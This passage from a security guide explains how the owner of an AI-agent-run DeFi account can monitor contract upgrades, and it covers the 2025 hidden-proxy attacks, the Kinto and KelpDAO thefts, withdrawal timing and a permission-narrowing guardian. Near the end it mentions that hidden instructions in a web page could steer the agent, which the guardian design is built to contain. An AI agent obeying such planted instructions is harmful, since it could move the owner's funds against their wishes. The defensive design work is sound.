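| Upgrade queued in a timelock | the full delay before new code runs | every route around the timelock |
| New implementation or beacon address | once the upgrade has happened | addresses in unusual storage slots, and changes reversed between two readings |
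| Upgrade event in the blockchain's log | in the same transaction as the upgrade | upgrades without an event, and false events |
| Unfamiliar code in a transaction trace | when somebody calls the contract | functions that nobody has called since the upgrade |

A change of admin can warn of a theft, but often too late for a person to act. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) examines thefts from bridges, which move tokens between blockchains. For seven of these thefts, the time between a privileged change, such as a new owner or new signers, and the theft is known. In four of the seven, the attackers took the money within an hour.

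A queued upgrade is the most useful signal because it includes the new implementation's address, so people can read the code before the upgrade takes effect. This signal appears only if the admin has to use the timelock. Zealynx describes an attack on a project called Humanity in which a validly signed upgrade replaced a token's code and the attacker then created new tokens. Humanity had no delay that could have given warning.

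The monitor can also regularly read the implementation's address from the proxy or its beacon. But even frequent readings would have missed the code that Arbitrum's Security Council installed and removed in one transaction. If the contract emits an upgrade event, that event might reveal such a change.

A trace records every call between contracts during a transaction, including each DELEGATECALL and the address whose code it ran. The agent can simulate its next call to get a trace before risking any money. A simulation covers only that function, that caller and the current state of the blockchain, so a clean trace of "supply" doesn't show what "withdraw" will do.

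### How often explorers miss the running code

Many people look up a contract's implementation on a block explorer, a website that displays blockchain data. Wang and colleagues compared their 83,085 upgraded contracts with what Etherscan and BscScan, its counterpart for BSC, displayed:

| Problem | Ethereum | BSC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer did not recognise the upgraded contract | 53,091 | 11,182 | 64,273 |
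| Explorer showed only part of the code in use | 61 | 663 | 724 |
| Explorer showed false logic | 319 | 0 | 319 |

The explorers therefore failed to recognise 77% of the upgraded contracts. Upgradehub, a site that tracks upgrades, had no upgrade history for 78,644 of them and an incomplete history for another 1,680.

The data end in 2023, and the explorers may have improved since. Many of the contracts are near-identical wallets, so the share of DeFi money behind unrecognised contracts could be much smaller than 77%. The 319 false displays are fewer but more dangerous, because a user who checks the page sees wrong information instead of none.

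A block explorer can display the wrong implementation even when nobody intends to steal. In one example from the study, a proxy stores the address of its real implementation in a custom slot and the address of a different contract in the ERC-1967 slot. According to a comment in the proxy's code, this lets Etherscan pick up the interface, the list of functions users can call. Someone reviewing the displayed contract would still be reading the wrong code.

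### The hidden proxies of 2025

In July 2025, researchers found that an attacker had inserted an extra contract into dozens of proxies on several blockchains. They called it CPIMP, for "clandestine proxy in the middle of proxy". Dedaub's *CPIMP Attack* lists EtherFi, Pendle and Origin among the affected projects.

Some developers deploy a proxy in one transaction and initialise it in another, which lets someone else initialise it first. The attacker used this gap to install a contract that passed most calls on to the implementation the developers had chosen. The developers' own initialisation then succeeded, and their application worked normally.

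Observers saw a working contract, and Etherscan showed the legitimate implementation. The attacker had produced misleading upgrade events, but these would not have been enough on their own because Etherscan also checks storage. The attacker had also put the legitimate address in a slot that an older type of proxy uses, and Etherscan displayed that address instead of the one in the ERC-1967 slot.

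Even a genuine upgrade didn't remove the attacker's hidden contract, because that contract wrote its own address back into the implementation slot after running the legitimate code. The log could then contain a correct event for the developers' new version while calls still went through the hidden contract.

In traces, an ordinary call to one of these proxies used two DELEGATECALLs instead of the expected one, the first to the hidden contract and the second from there to the legitimate implementation. David Benchimol and Ruslan Kasheparov of the security company Venn had noticed suspicious initialisations, and Benchimol alerted Dedaub on 8 July. Dedaub then searched its transaction database for other affected contracts.

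A second DELEGATECALL doesn't prove an attack, since many legitimate contracts use code from shared libraries, so the owner needs a list of the addresses that should appear in the trace. They also need to check the proxy before they start monitoring it, because a monitor that reports only changes will treat a hidden contract that is already there as normal. A small test deposit is also weak evidence that the proxy is safe, because the attacker could make the contract behave differently for particular functions and callers.

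OWASP's *SC10:2026 Proxy & Upgradeability Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that such backdoors lay dormant for months, while Dedaub says weeks. The attacker was waiting for the contracts to hold more money. A public fix at one project could have prompted thefts at the others, so SEAL 911, an emergency response group, coordinated the projects privately over 36 hours so that most could act at about the same time. A depositor who relied on public announcements would have had no warning.

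Some of the hidden contracts rejected any transaction that moved more than 90% of a balance. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026) write that projects such as Pendle had to recover their funds in smaller batches. Most affected projects got their money back, but an attacker used the same technique against the USPD protocol in December.

### Kinto

Kinto, a blockchain project whose K token ran on Arbitrum, was not among those rescued. Venn said it had tried to warn every vulnerable project but that the token "was not found despite being vulnerable", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Kinto token crashes; community claims rug pull, Kinto claims hack*. According to the founder's timeline in Rekt's *Just Bad Luck?*, the disclosure came at 20:17 UTC on 9 July and the attack at 08:40 the next morning. The Defiant's *Kinto Token Tanks 90% as Backdoor Disclosure Lets Attacker Mint 110,000 Tokens*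 describes the disclosure as unintentional.

The attacker upgraded the K token, created 110,000 tokens and used them to take about $1.55 million from pools on Uniswap and Morpho. The token's price fell from $7.68 to $0.50 within a day. Some holders accused the team of a rug pull because investors' tokens had recently become available for sale, but Venn's statement supports the team's account of a hack. Kinto announced in September that it was closing (The Defiant, *Ethereum L2 Kinto Shuts Down Months After Exploit as Fundraising Options Disappeared*).

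The disclosure gave the attacker a reason to act at once. It also gave anyone holding K about 12 hours to sell, but only if they knew the token had the flaw. They would not have learned this from Etherscan, and Kinto's team had no earlier warning to pass on.

### The timing condition

The owner gets the whole deposit out only if

detection + decision + revocation + withdrawal < notice period

Each term on the left is a length of time. Revocation here means cancelling the pool's token allowance and stopping new deposits.

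Suppose the example account has 60,000 USDC in the lending pool when an upgrade enters the timelock. The monitor takes 10 minutes to detect it, and the owner takes 12 hours to decide because the alert arrives at night and the new code needs a review. Revocation takes negligible time. The pool has little free cash, so the account can withdraw only 2,000 USDC an hour and needs 30 hours to withdraw everything. The full response takes 42 hours and 10 minutes.

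| Notice period | Time left to withdraw | Withdrawn | Still in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 35 hours 50 minutes | 60,000 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 11 hours 50 minutes | about 23,667 | about 36,333 |
| None | none | 0 | 60,000 |

A faster decision helps a great deal when there is some notice. If the owner decided in 10 minutes instead of 12 hours, about 12,667 USDC would remain in the pool when the 24-hour notice ended. Even with an instant response, 12,000 would remain, because the account can withdraw only 48,000 in 24 hours at 2,000 an hour. The owner can ensure a full withdrawal in time only by depositing less. With a 12-hour decision and 24 hours' notice, the account can keep at most about 23,667 USDC in the pool and still withdraw it all.

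The withdrawal rate is the hardest number to estimate because other depositors can see the same queued upgrade and, if they distrust it, will compete for the same available liquidity. An owner who measures the rate on a quiet day will probably overestimate it. Assuming a fixed decision time is also optimistic for an organisation that needs several signatures.

Kinto's timeline would have left little time to withdraw after a 12-hour decision. With 12 hours and 23 minutes' notice, someone withdrawing from a pool under the same conditions would have had 13 minutes to do so, enough to recover about 433 USDC.

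### Which response comes first

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the agent's software | new calls by that software | allowances, deposits and the delegation itself, if a thief has the agent's key |
| Revoking the delegation | every call through that delegation | allowances and deposits |
| Cancelling the pool's allowance | collection of USDC from the account by the pool | deposits |
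| Withdrawing | loss of the amount already withdrawn | the rest of the deposit, and the withdrawn money if the allowance remains |

Revoking the agent's delegation after a pool upgrade protects only the money the agent might have sent later. The pool's new code can still use the allowance and the deposit without the delegation.

The order of the steps also matters. In the case with 24 hours' notice, suppose the account holds another 40,000 USDC and the pool has an unlimited allowance. If the owner only revokes the delegation, hostile code can take all 100,000 USDC. Withdrawing 23,667 without cancelling the allowance doesn't reduce the loss, because the new code can take the withdrawn money from the account. Cancelling the allowance before withdrawing reduces the loss to 36,333.

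A sensible sequence for a suspicious upgrade is:

1. Cancel the allowance and disable the permission to deposit, in one transaction if the account can combine them.
2. Withdraw, starting with whatever the pool can pay at once.
3. Revoke the permission to withdraw when the position is empty.

Cancelling the pool's USDC approval comes first, even if the new code is already running, because it involves only the USDC contract and the pool cannot block it. A withdrawal depends on the pool's code, so it may fail or pay nothing. If the agent is making the withdrawal, it should keep running during that step. If the owner suspects the agent too, they should revoke all its permissions and withdraw with the main key.

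### Automatic responses and false alarms

Most of the 42 hours in the example come from the slow withdrawal, which the owner can do little to speed up after the alert. They can shorten the 12 hours by letting software act on some signals without asking them first. This cannot help if the upgrade and the theft happen in a single transaction, as they did at Radiant on Arbitrum.

Automatic withdrawals will sometimes respond to harmless upgrades. At 5% annual interest, keeping 60,000 USDC out of the pool for a day costs about 8 USDC in lost interest. If the pool also charged 0.1% for withdrawals, the total would be about 68 USDC. Automatic withdrawals would therefore pay for themselves if at least one in about 880 prevented the loss of the full 60,000 USDC.

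If an account has borrowed, withdrawing its collateral could trigger a liquidation, so one false alarm could cost thousands of USDC. The software should repay the loan first or leave the decision to a person.

Frequent alerts also make people careless. Twenty contracts that are each upgraded twice a year would produce 40 alerts a year, even if every upgrade was legitimate. The monitor can skip the alert for any upgrade whose code hash the owner has approved in advance.

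The software can take the least disruptive actions in response to the weakest signals. If a signer changes, it can stop new deposits and notify the owner. If an upgrade with unapproved code is queued, it can also cancel the allowance and give the owner a deadline to decide, which is the last moment when a full withdrawal is still possible. If the owner hasn't answered by then, the software withdraws. With 48 hours' notice and a 30-hour withdrawal, the deadline is 18 hours after the upgrade enters the queue. Allowing for a slower withdrawal would make it earlier.

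A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing, so the agent should deposit only if it has recent confirmation that the monitor is working. Withdrawals should not require this confirmation.

### A guardian that can only narrow permissions

The automatic software needs some power over the account, which makes its key a target. The owner can limit the damage by making it a guardian that can reduce the agent's permissions but never extend them. If P is the set of calls the agent may make before the guardian acts and P′ the set afterwards, the rule is

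P′ ⊆ P

| The guardian may | The guardian may not |
|---|---|
| disable the permission to deposit | re-enable a permission or sign a new one |
| lower a deposit limit | raise a limit |
| set a token allowance to zero | create or increase an allowance |
| withdraw to the owner's account | choose another recipient |

A thief who steals the guardian's key can interrupt the agent but can't take the money, as with a Morpho Sentinel's key, so the owner can let the guardian act on weaker evidence. Ahmadvand and colleagues similarly advise bridge operators to keep the keys that stop a bridge separate from the keys that move its assets.

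The owner should not let the guardian disable the permissions to withdraw and to repay loans, so that a false alarm cannot trap the deposit or lead to a liquidation. Restoring anything the guardian has disabled should require the owner's signature, even though a false alarm will then last until the owner wakes up.

It is better to give these powers to a separate guardian than to the agent, because the guardian keeps working when the agent has crashed or been compromised. If the agent held them, hidden instructions in a web page might cause it to leave a pool, but these powers would not let it enter a new one.

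### KelpDAO, April 2026

All five monitoring signals concern changes to a contract on the owner's list. In April 2026, lenders on Aave were exposed to large losses without any such change. KelpDAO issues a token, rsETH, to people who deposit ETH. A bridge built with LayerZero's messaging system locks rsETH on Ethereum and issues copies on other blockchains. When someone sends copies back, the bridge releases the same amount of rsETH on Ethereum.

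KelpDAO had set up the route from a network called Unichain so that one verifier could approve a message. OpenZeppelin, which sells security services, says this was a common default, although LayerZero recommended several verifiers. The theft on 18 April went as follows:

1. According to LayerZero, the attackers took over two nodes from which the verifier read blockchain data and knocked other nodes offline.
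2. The false data led the verifier to approve a transfer that had never taken place on Unichain. At 17:35 UTC, the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.
3. The attackers supplied 89,567 rsETH to Aave as collateral and borrowed about 82,650 WETH, a token that represents ETH, worth about $191 million.
4. From 18:52 UTC, Aave's Guardian froze the rsETH markets.

Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) states that nobody compromised its contracts. An agent with WETH in one of these pools would have seen the same admin, implementation and code as the day before, so a check of the pool's code hash would have passed.

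The lenders still could not withdraw. By 20 April, borrowers had taken almost all the WETH in Aave's pools on Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base, Linea and Mantle, leaving less than $20 on each network. The withdrawal rate in the timing condition had fallen almost to zero, so a quick decision would no longer have helped.

Aave estimated that unpaid loans would come to $123.7 million if all rsETH holders shared the loss, or $230.1 million if it fell only on those outside Ethereum. In the second case, the shortfall on Mantle would have been 71% of the WETH that lenders had supplied. Other organisations later helped to cover the gap. The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* reports contributions of more than $320 million.

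The Guardian imposed a freeze 77 minutes after the theft. Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026) explains that the freeze stopped new deposits of rsETH and new loans against it but did not affect existing positions, so it could not bring back the WETH. In the comments below the announcement, one participant objected that guardians "operate on human timelines" and called for automatic responses. Others suggested limiting how much people can borrow in a given period.

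Ahmadvand and colleagues give a formula for what such a limit can achieve:

loss ≤ min(V, C₀ + r × Δ)

V is the value at risk, C₀ the amount that can leave at once, r the rate at which this allowance refills, and Δ the time until somebody stops the outflow. With $1 million available at once, a refill of $1 million a day and a stop after one hour, the modelled loss for KelpDAO's bridge is at most about $1.04 million, provided the attackers cannot remove the limit. For a lending pool, a limit on all outflows would also delay withdrawals by honest depositors. A limit on new loans against each type of collateral would protect lenders without that delay.

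Other data did reveal the problem. Ethereum had accepted message number 308 from Unichain when Unichain had sent only 307, and the bridge's balance fell from 116,723 rsETH to 223. Automatic monitoring of either the message numbers or the balance could have raised an alarm before the attackers finished borrowing. The single-verifier setting was public even before the theft. Ahmadvand and colleagues found that a weakness had been visible before 21 of 29 bridge thefts that did not involve a code bug, although they designed their checks after studying those thefts.

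An owner who lends WETH therefore has to monitor both the pool and the collateral it accepts. In Kinto's case too, the attacker used counterfeit K tokens to drain about 577 ETH from lending pools, according to DefiLlama's *Kinto Bridge (K)*. For each large collateral token, the owner can check who can create more of it and how its bridges verify transfers. The agent can also watch the pool's free cash and start withdrawing when it falls below, say, twice the owner's deposit. This may still be too late in a fast attack, so the owner still needs to limit the deposit.

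The monitor depends on nodes for its data, just as LayerZero's verifier did. If an attacker controls the only node the monitor uses, that node can keep reporting the old implementation address long after an upgrade. OpenZeppelin repeats SEAL 911's advice to compare answers from several independent providers and treat any mismatch as a possible attack. A mismatch should stop new deposits from the owner's account until the sources agree again.
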